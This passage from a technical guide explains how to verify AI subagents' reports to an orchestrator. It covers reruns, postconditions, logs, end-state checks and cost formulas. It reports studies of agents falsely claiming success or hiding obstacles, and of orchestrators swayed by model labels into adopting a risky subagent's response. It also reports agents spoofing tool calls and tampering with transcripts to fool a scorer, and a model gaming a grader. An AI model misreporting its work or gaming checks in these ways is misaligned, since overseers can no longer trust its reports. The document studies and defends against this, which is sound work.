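The checking program only reads data, so it can run repeatedly without changing anything. It returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because a recent change may not be visible yet. After an ambiguous response, the system waits, checks the state, and repeats the action only if the check returns false. It also attaches a key to each request so that a service that supports such keys can recognise and ignore a repeat.

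Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested this method in a simulated environment, using one small model, two workflows and deliberately injected faults. They report significantly fewer duplicate actions and a similar rate of task success. The main drawback is that a developer has to write a postcondition for each kind of action, because software cannot infer one from the call alone. The check will miss anything the postcondition leaves out.

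*ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that checks similar conditions before and after each tool call. In 6.3% of its rejections, the service had returned a success code with an empty or useless response. But an empty response may be the correct answer to a search, so the postcondition has to specify whether the task requires a result.

### Repeating tests and calculations

A test result can depend on something in the subagent's workspace, such as an old build or a file that the subagent never committed. To rule this out, the orchestrator's runtime can take a fresh copy of the code, install the project's listed requirements, and run the tests there. The runtime should use the project's standard test command rather than one the subagent chose.

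In two of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, users found problems by repeating the work. In one, an agent reported a change meant to fix an error in displaying saved sessions. The user rebuilt the program, tried a new session checkpoint and found it "broken still". In another, an agent pushed a fix for a check that was failing on Windows. After more attempted repairs, the user reported that the project's automated checks were still failing and offered to move the session to a Windows machine.

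A rerun uses the same tests, so it misses the same problems. All 225 tests in the pull-request session would probably have passed again in a clean environment, and the pull request would still have been out of date.

Repeating a calculation has a similar limit. Running a subagent's code again will expose a reported total that the code did not produce, but it won't expose a wrong method, because the code will produce the same wrong total every time.

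*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence of how often agents build on invalid results. It tests agents on multi-stage data analyses, including points where the evidence does not justify going ahead. Experts audited a sample of the final reports and estimated that agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of those points (interval 31% to 61%). The interval is wide because the sample contained only 40 such decisions. Among 20 decisions where it was right to proceed, agents claimed too much in their reports in 30%.

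The execution record was a poor guide to what those reports concluded. When the evidence did not justify going ahead, an execution-based scorer judged the agents' route correct 17% of the time, while experts who considered the route's meaning judged it correct 50% of the time. This is probably because an agent can run an invalid calculation and then leave it out of its report. An invalid step in the log is therefore a reason to check the conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion relies on that step.

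To find a faulty method, someone has to question its assumptions or solve the problem another way. For the refund formula in the table, an accountant could work through three real refunds by hand and compare the totals with the program's.

### Checking sources again

NabaOS normally checks claims against receipts, but it can't issue receipts when another company's agent makes its own tool calls. For those agents, Basu proposes five checks on the finished answer.

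| NabaOS's check | What the program does | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Confirms, for example, that a stock price is a number | An invented number |
| Source | Fetches every cited page again | A real page that is wrong |
| Calculation | Repeats arithmetic, code and data conversions | A correct calculation with the wrong formula |
| Dates | Looks for impossible or inconsistent dates | A false but plausible date |
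| Independent source | Looks up important facts elsewhere | A mistake that both sources share |

The 78.4% detection rate given earlier for invented citations comes from fetching pages again. Basu gives no separate detection rates for the other four checks.

Basu created these errors by citing pages that the agent had never fetched. A second fetch shows whether the page exists now and supports the claim, but it can't directly test whether the agent fetched it. If a model cites a real page from memory and happens to describe it correctly, the citation will pass, so checking whether the agent opened the page requires the execution record.

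The runtime can make this check more reliable by saving the text of each page when the subagent first fetches it. If the new copy differs from the subagent's report, a checker can use the saved text to tell whether the subagent misreported the page or the page has changed.

The checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, compared with less than 15 for checking receipts. Basu considers this too slow for interactive use. It would add little to the delay when an orchestrator has already waited several minutes for a subagent.

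Comparing the report with an independent source is the only one of the five checks that can show that a cited page is wrong. In Basu's example, an agent reports that a stock closed at $150, and another service gives $148.50. The program flags the difference, but someone still has to find out which figure is right, or whether the two refer to different times. The second source also has to get its data independently, because two websites that copy their prices from the same supplier will agree even when the supplier is wrong.

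### What "Fully Verified" means in NabaOS

Basu compared NabaOS's trust levels with the benchmark's answers. Claims at the highest level, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7% of the time. The rate fell to 94.2% for "Mostly Verified", 82.5% for "Partial" and 23.4% for "Unreliable". According to Basu, most of the wrong claims marked "Fully Verified" came from tools that had returned incorrect data.

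The 98.7% figure depends on which errors the benchmark contains. Basu inserted six types of error, and none is a wrong tool output, a mistaken target or a narrow test. The benchmark therefore can't show how often such errors would go undetected in real use. Basu lists the use of synthetic errors as a limitation.

In the pull-request session, NabaOS could have matched both "225 tests passed" and "I pushed the branch" to genuine receipts. If a checker treated the whole report as verified, the user would have received a false "Done" marked with the highest trust level. Coding agents often overstate their success in this way, so the rate for their reports could be well below 98.7%.

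### Whether the module is safe to release

For the payments module, the orchestrator can replace "safe to release" with conditions that someone can check:

- The files in the release have the same hashes as the files the subagent tested.
- All 51 tests pass in a clean environment, including the 3 that were skipped.
- A payment and a refund succeed in the provider's test system and appear in its records.
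- The provider's current documentation still supports the settings that the module uses.

If these conditions hold, the subagent can report that the module meets them, and the record and the end state together can confirm the report. The log alone could not establish this, because the third condition tests the module against a real service.

"Safe" also covers faults that nobody has thought to test for, and it depends on how much risk the company will accept. A module that is safe enough for a trial with ten customers may not be safe enough for ten million, and no tool call can decide whether it is. Yang and colleagues recommend that a responsible reviewer keep authority over deployment and security approval. The subagent's brief should therefore be to report whether the conditions are met, and the release decision should stay with the person responsible for the consequences.

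### Outcomes or records

Researchers disagree about whether to judge agents mainly by the outcome of their work or by the record of how they did it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) makes a strong case for checking outcomes. Advani studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the final state of the database shows otherwise. In one example, an airline's agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

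Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, the share was 75.8% of failures where the agent had stated whether it succeeded. The AppWorld figure comes from only two agent designs and models that are now old.

Advani then asked five language models to detect the false successes in the customer-service tasks from records of the conversations and tool calls. Advani measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. A simple text classifier scored 0.83. It found 72% of the false successes by flagging a tenth of the runs, though half of its flags were wrong. Advani recommends using such classifiers to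 choose cases for review, and checking the final state directly when the stakes are high.

These results are evidence against asking a model to read a record and decide whether the task succeeded, but weaker evidence against the claim-by-claim checks described earlier. On AppWorld, false successes typically had long runs of read requests with no change to the data. Requiring every claimed change to cite a call that changes data would catch some of them. The judges were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. FaithDetector did well with a newer model, but human annotators had labelled its test claims from the work records, so its result doesn't show that it could find a failure visible only in a database.

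In the telecom tasks, where the simulated user could also check the system's state, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. Independent checking may discourage false claims, but this was one domain with 15 false successes, and Advani does not treat the lower rate as proof of causation.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that outcomes alone are not enough. They cite agents that were supposed to reproduce figures by running scripts but read the answers from text files. The figures were correct, so they would pass a check of the outcome. If such an agent reported that it had run the scripts, only the log would show that the report was false.

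Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent gets a correct result matters because a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working when the setting changes. This argument is weaker for an orchestrator, which often needs just one result. But the agent's method still matters if the orchestrator wanted to know whether the scripts still work, because copying figures doesn't test the scripts.

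The expected state in an outcome check can also be wrong, which makes an accurate report of success look false. Kirgis and colleagues used logs to review the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found errors or ambiguities in 25. When they excluded those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Advani used a successor to this benchmark, which may not have the same faults.

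Reading many logs requires model judges, which can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than doing the task, though they don't claim that log analysis is sufficient. Advani's results suggest that this response holds only if the judge is asked something specific, such as whether the agent ran a particular script, rather than whether the agent succeeded.

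An agent can reach the correct end state and still give a false report. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes while breaking a rule or misleading the user. For example, an agent might change a booking correctly, leaving the database exactly as it should be, but then give the customer the wrong price or invent a policy. They tested three models on τ-bench and found such violations in 27% to 78% of the successes. These figures also count broken company rules and ignored requests, so they are not a rate of false reports, and a model judge made many of the assessments.

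A checker needs to examine both the execution record and the end state. The log would show the successful push but not that the pull request was unchanged. The copied figures were correct, so checking them would not reveal that the scripts had never run. When the record and the end state disagree, the end state is usually better evidence of the result, and the record is usually better evidence of what the agent did.

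### False reports and dishonest reports

If a claim conflicts with the record or the end state, the report is false. This doesn't show that the subagent meant to deceive. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment when it makes the claim, in a setting that requires faithful reporting. In symbols, there is an honesty bug if:

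F = 1, and S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p) for some statement p

F is 1 when the task requires faithful reporting. The model's judgment is j and its output is y. S is 1 if the judgment or output affirms p and 0 if it denies p.

In the first payments report, p is "all 51 tests pass". The report affirms p, so S(y, p) = 1, but call c5 shows that p is false. The log doesn't show S(j, p). The subagent may have counted skipped tests as passes, or the runtime may have shortened the output before the model received it. In either case, the model would have sincerely reported a mistaken judgment. The false report would be an honesty bug only if the model had judged that some tests did not pass but reported that they all did. Xiao and colleagues use a similar example of a failed test and conclude that the log and the report alone are not enough to determine whether the model was honest.

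A claim could also match the record and still be dishonest. This would happen if a model believed that a test had failed but reported that it passed, and the test had in fact passed. The definition covers only explicit claims, so leaving out the edit in c6 would not count as dishonest, even if the subagent did it on purpose.

A log of the text the model received can narrow the possibilities by showing whether the model ever saw the skipped tests. Smyth and colleagues point out that the tool records contradicting an overclaim were already in the agent's context, which makes missing information a less likely explanation, though an agent can overlook what is in its context. They also note that their agents were not instructed or pressured to lie, and they cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which agents faced with broken tools or missing files concealed the obstacle and reported success.

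The best direct evidence of a model's judgment is the reasoning text it produced before the report. If the model writes "one test failed" in that text and then reports that all tests passed, an honesty bug is likely. Many commercial services provide only a summary of this text or none of it. The text can also be incomplete or misleading. Xiao and colleagues cite a case in which a model's reasoning described replying without tool calls, but the model then tried to upload data to an outside site. Answers the subagent gives when asked afterwards are weaker evidence, because they may reflect a judgment it formed later.

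The orchestrator can reject a false claim without knowing its cause, but a developer needs to know the cause to prevent similar claims. Xiao and colleagues suggest keeping the model fixed and varying how the surrounding software stores or summarises a failed result. If the false reports stop when the model receives the full output, the developer should fix the software that shortened the output.

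## Choosing what to check and acting on a mismatch

An orchestrator that reran every test and reopened every source would repeat much of the work it had delegated. Instead, it can run quick checks on every claim and reserve slower ones for claims that would do real damage if they were false.

### Three levels of checking

A program needs only a fraction of a second to look up a call ID and compare the claimed values with the recorded ones, so it can do this for every claim in every report.

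A model judge takes longer, so it should read only the claims that would change the orchestrator's next step if they were false. Yang and colleagues contrast two errors. In one, an agent gave a wrong count in a comparison of directories, but the comparison was still usable. The other is the report, described earlier, that a fix was "already on that PR", which could have led a reader to believe that the merged code contained the fix.

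Reruns and direct checks of the end state make sense for the few claims where an error would have serious consequences. In the payments audit, the tests are worth rerunning because the release depends on their result.

The level of checking should depend on how the orchestrator will use a claim, not on whether the claim looks suspicious. A false claim that passes the first check may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work will read the report instead of retracing the actions. Claims that go into a progress file or another agent's brief therefore need a closer check than claims the orchestrator uses once.

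### When a check pays for itself

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

q·r·L > c + (1 − q)·f·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of claims that are false or unsupported | 0.205 |
| r | Share of those claims that the check catches | 0.87 |
| f | Share of sound claims that the check wrongly flags | 0.022 |
| c | Cost of checking one claim | 1 minute (invented) |
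| h | Cost of handling one false alarm | 5 minutes (invented) |
| L | Extra cost of acting on a false claim instead of catching it now | To be found |

The first three values follow from the FaithDetector results given earlier. Checking 1,000 claims would take 1,000 minutes, and handling about 18 false alarms would take another 90. Dividing these 1,090 minutes by the 178 unfaithful claims caught gives a break-even loss of about 6 minutes per unfaithful claim. The check is worth running if acting on an unfaithful claim usually wastes more time than that.

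The result depends heavily on q. If only 5% of claims were unfaithful, the break-even loss would rise to about 25 minutes. False alarms affect it less here, but if each one took an hour to handle, the break-even loss would nearly double, to 11.5 minutes.

The same rule explains why the slowest checks should come last. The table shows the rule applied to all three levels, with h still at 5 minutes. The values for the lookup and the rerun are invented, except for the rerun's q, which is the share of unfaithful claims among those FaithDetector did not flag.

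| Check | q | r | f | c | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID lookup | 0.205 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Model judge | 0.205 | 0.87 | 0.022 | 1 minute | 6 minutes |
| Rerun of a claim the judge did not flag | 0.033 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 20 minutes | 11 hours |

False alarms account for nearly all the time spent on the lookup. If a program automatically returned each bad citation to the subagent in 6 seconds instead of 5 minutes, the break-even loss would fall to about 5 seconds. The rerun has a high threshold partly because it is slow and partly because the judge has already caught most of the false claims. A faulty release could easily waste more than 11 hours of work, but a wrong line in a summary usually won't.

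These values come from coding agents' reports to human developers, so a team should estimate q for its own subagents by checking a sample of reports by hand. The rule also uses averages, which suit repeated decisions, but the worst case matters more for a single irreversible action.

### What a missed claim costs

Yang and colleagues measured what followed when a user challenged a false or unsupported claim.

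| Follow-up per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded agent time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |

The break-even loss of 6 minutes falls between the median and the mean. With L at the mean of 12.71 minutes, the model judge would save about 2.3 minutes per claim checked and use 1.1. With L at the median of 5.57 minutes, it would save slightly less time than it used. The mean is the right figure for a policy covering many claims, since it includes the few cases that take much longer than the rest.

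But these times do not measure L directly. They cover the agent's responses and tool calls, including waits, and leave out the gaps before each new user message, so they measure agent time rather than human labour. If a user spent half an hour working out why a server still failed, that half hour would not be counted. The times also exclude any damage the false claim did before the user noticed it.

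However, some of the recorded time went on work that an earlier check would not have avoided. In the pull-request session, the agent still had to push its changes to the right repository regardless of who found the mistake, so L should include only the extra time caused by finding it late.

A model labelled 40.28% of the user messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some of the difference may reflect frustration with broken software rather than with the report.

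### Responding to each outcome

When the outcome is "matched", the orchestrator can rely on what the claim states, but not on a broader conclusion. For any other outcome, it should choose one of five responses.

| Response | When it fits | Example from the payments audit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the claim and keep the sound part | The record contains the right answer | Change "All 51 tests pass" to "48 passed and 3 were skipped, before the edit to file 7 [c5]" |
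| Send back the discrepancy | The subagent can supply the evidence or finish the work | "None of your calls ran the linter. Run it and cite the call, or report it as not done." |
| Reassign the work | The subagent repeats the claim or fails again | Give files 10–12 to a new subagent |
| Pass the claim on, marked as unverified | Nobody can settle it yet, and no costly decision depends on it | "The subagent reports that the provider has retired the old setting. The page would not load again." |
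| Stop | A costly or irreversible step depends on the claim | Hold the release until the tests pass on the current files |

The orchestrator can often correct a "contradicted" claim straight from the log, but it usually has to send a "no record" claim back. If a claim is "not checkable", the orchestrator must gather more evidence, pass the claim on with a warning, or stop.

Rejecting a whole claim can discard useful work. The agent that listed seven places with a new tooltip was wrong about the chart button, but Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the places it had updated and flagging only the button. They also recommend that a correction name the claim it revises, the work that remains and the record that would confirm it.

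The orchestrator should correct every copy of the claim that another agent might read. When the agent with the to-do files admitted that 10 items were pending, not 14, it also corrected the number in the project's status file. That change reached the main branch through a pull request. If the agent had corrected only its message to the user, the next agent to open the file would have found the wrong count.

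When the orchestrator sends a discrepancy back to the subagent, it should name the exact object that failed. The user who reported that a saved session was "broken still" had tried a particular checkpoint, and Yang and colleagues suggest using that same checkpoint in the next check. Otherwise the subagent could test an easier case and report success again.

The subagent also needs a way to dispute the finding, since about 9% of FaithDetector's alarms were false. It could cite another call or point out that the checker misread the output. The orchestrator should reassign the work after a set number of attempts, perhaps two. The new subagent should get the original brief and the files, but not the rejected report, which could lead it to repeat the same mistake.

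Unfaithful claims often occur together in a report, so finding one raises q for the rest. If q rose to 0.4, the model judge's break-even loss would fall from about 6 minutes to about 3.

### Citations across several levels

A claim can lose its evidence when one agent summarises another's report. Suppose the payments subagent had delegated the test run to its own subagent, which made call t1.

| Level | If the citation is lost | If the citation survives |
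|---|---|---|
| Test agent | 48 passed, 3 skipped [test-agent/t1] | 48 passed, 3 skipped [test-agent/t1] |
| Payments subagent | The test agent reports that the tests pass | 48 passed, 3 skipped, before I edited file 7 [test-agent/t1] |
| Orchestrator | The module is fully tested | 48 passed and 3 were skipped before the last edit [test-agent/t1]. Nobody has rerun the tests. |

In the middle column, each agent cites the report below it, if it cites anything. A checker at the top can confirm that the payments subagent wrote that the tests pass, but the subagent's report doesn't cite the test output. In the right-hand column, every level cites the original call, so a checker can compare the final answer with the output directly.

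For this to work, call IDs have to be unique across the whole run, which is why the example includes the agent's name. Each level also has to preserve the numbers, the version tested and any warning that a claim is unverified. An agent may shorten the wording, but if it broadens the conclusion, it has made a new claim that needs its own check. No one can check the citation if the log has been deleted, so a team should keep the log as long as anyone may rely on the report.

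The matching program described earlier returns "no record" when another agent made the cited call. For a relayed claim, it should instead accept the call if the report credits the agent that made it and the log shows that the reporting agent started that agent, directly or through other agents.

Yang and colleagues propose something similar for the progress records that agents leave for later sessions. These records would store established results with their evidence and list pending checks separately. In the payments example, the test result would go under established results, and "rerun the tests after the edit to file 7" would go under pending checks. The researchers have not yet tested how this format affects readers' decisions.

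### Errors that the orchestrator adds

Careful checks on subagents achieve little if the orchestrator then passes on the unchecked version. There is little published evidence on this point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of a draft, written by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. In the review, Mythos 5 stated that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. It attributed this finding to internal reports and preliminary measurements, and gave no rate. It also recommended that Anthropic acknowledge its limited testing of multi-agent settings. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to analyse such settings in future.

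Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Even so, a model that describes its own work accurately can still repeat a subagent's false claim.

The orchestrator's final answer needs the same checks as a subagent's report. A program that doesn't understand the task can still compare the answer with the subagents' reports and flag any claim that has lost its citation or its "unverified" label, or that gives a different number.

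### Orchestrators swayed by a model's label

An orchestrator may also trust a report because of who appears to have written it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with TrustFork, a set of 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator works with four subagents. They gave one subagent a risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had chosen.

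The orchestrator saw a label for each subagent that gave the subagent's model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it came from the orchestrator's own model family. Some labels were true, some were false, and in one condition the researchers hid them. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in up to three agent programs each, for 16 combinations of model and program and 27,826 valid runs.

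The table shows the effect of swapping the family labels, so that an outside model appeared to be a relative and vice versa.

| Share of tasks in which | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent received work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what the agents did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

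The first row probably overstates the effect of the label. The share of tasks in which the risky subagent received work is a more direct measure of the orchestrator's choice, and it rose by only 15 percentage points. The models behind the labels may also have differed between the two conditions, as they do in the paper's side-by-side examples, so some of the increase may come from weaker or less careful subagents.

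Even when another subagent presented evidence contradicting the risky response, the orchestrator adopted that response or let the risky subagent act in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 combinations. After a correction from the same model family, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% after a correction from a different family.

The timing of a correction also mattered. When all four subagents had replied and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action had finished, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. An orchestrator should therefore check a claim before acting on it, even if running the same check in a batch at the end would be more efficient.

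Mao and colleagues tested three defences with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3:

- **Hiding the labels** improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three agent programs, although the harm at the end of the task rose slightly in two of them.
- **Proving that the labels were genuine** was followed by more harm in all three programs. Like a subagent's signature on its own report, the proof shows who is speaking but not whether the claim is true.
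- **Requiring a check before any action** improved six of eight measures in two programs but only two of eight in the third, OpenClaw. Orchestrators there saw a safer response in only 20.0% of tasks, so the check often had little to work with.

The required check added between 55 and 188 seconds per task, which gives a rough idea of c in a working system.

The rates depend on the experiment's design, because one subagent in every task had a risky goal. A language model scored most of the results, though it agreed fairly well with experts on a sample of 96 runs. Still, hiding the labels is an easy precaution. A developer can remove model names from subagents' reports before the orchestrator reads them and instead attach the result of each check to the claim it tested.

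### Training on check results

Sending a discrepancy back affects only the current run. A developer could also use the results of many checks to train the model, which might make its later reports more accurate. Yang and colleagues suggest that this feedback should name the false claim, the discrepancy and the record that settles it.

Such feedback would be more precise than the common reinforcement learning practice, described by Smyth and colleagues, of giving one score to a whole run. A false sentence in a successful run can earn the same reward as the good work around it. The Claude Opus 5 card gives an example from training, a visual puzzle about a folded cube. The model guessed answer B in its private reasoning, but claimed in its reply that it had examined how the diagonals met. A grader that checked only the letter could not have told this reply from a real solution.

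Honesty training on one kind of task may not carry over to another. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful, and responded by training it on impossible tasks with rewards for admitting failure. According to Smyth and colleagues, the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed 48.4% of the reviews they left unfinished. This doesn't show that the training failed, because there was no untrained version for comparison and the reviews, though long, were possible to complete.

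A model may also learn to satisfy the checker instead of reporting accurately. It could put false claims in vague sentences that the checker doesn't extract, or run a trivial test just to have a tool call to cite. It could also try to alter the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Some agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of spoofed tool calls. A developer who trains on check results should therefore check reports against a log that the agent cannot write to.

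Another risk is that the model learns to hedge everything, as in the over-hedged report described earlier. The example below uses two methods to score three reports on the files read, the tests and the linter. The first method subtracts 2 points for each false claim. The second also adds 1 point for each result reported accurately, including an accurate "not done".

| Payments report | Penalty only | Penalty and credit |
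|---|---|---|
| "All 12 files read. All 51 tests pass. The linter is clean." | −6 | −6 |
| "9 of 12 files read. 48 tests passed and 3 were skipped before my last edit. Linter not run." | 0 | 3 |
| "I cannot confirm any results." | 0 | 0 |

The penalty alone gives the model no reason to prefer the second report to the third. The credit gives it one, but it also lets an agent that did no work earn 3 points by writing "not done" three times, so the developer needs a separate score for the work itself, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

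Keeping some checks out of training would also help. For example, people could audit a random sample of reports each month. If the model's score from the automatic checker rises while the share of false claims found in the audit stays the same, the model has probably learned to score well on the checker without reporting more accurately.
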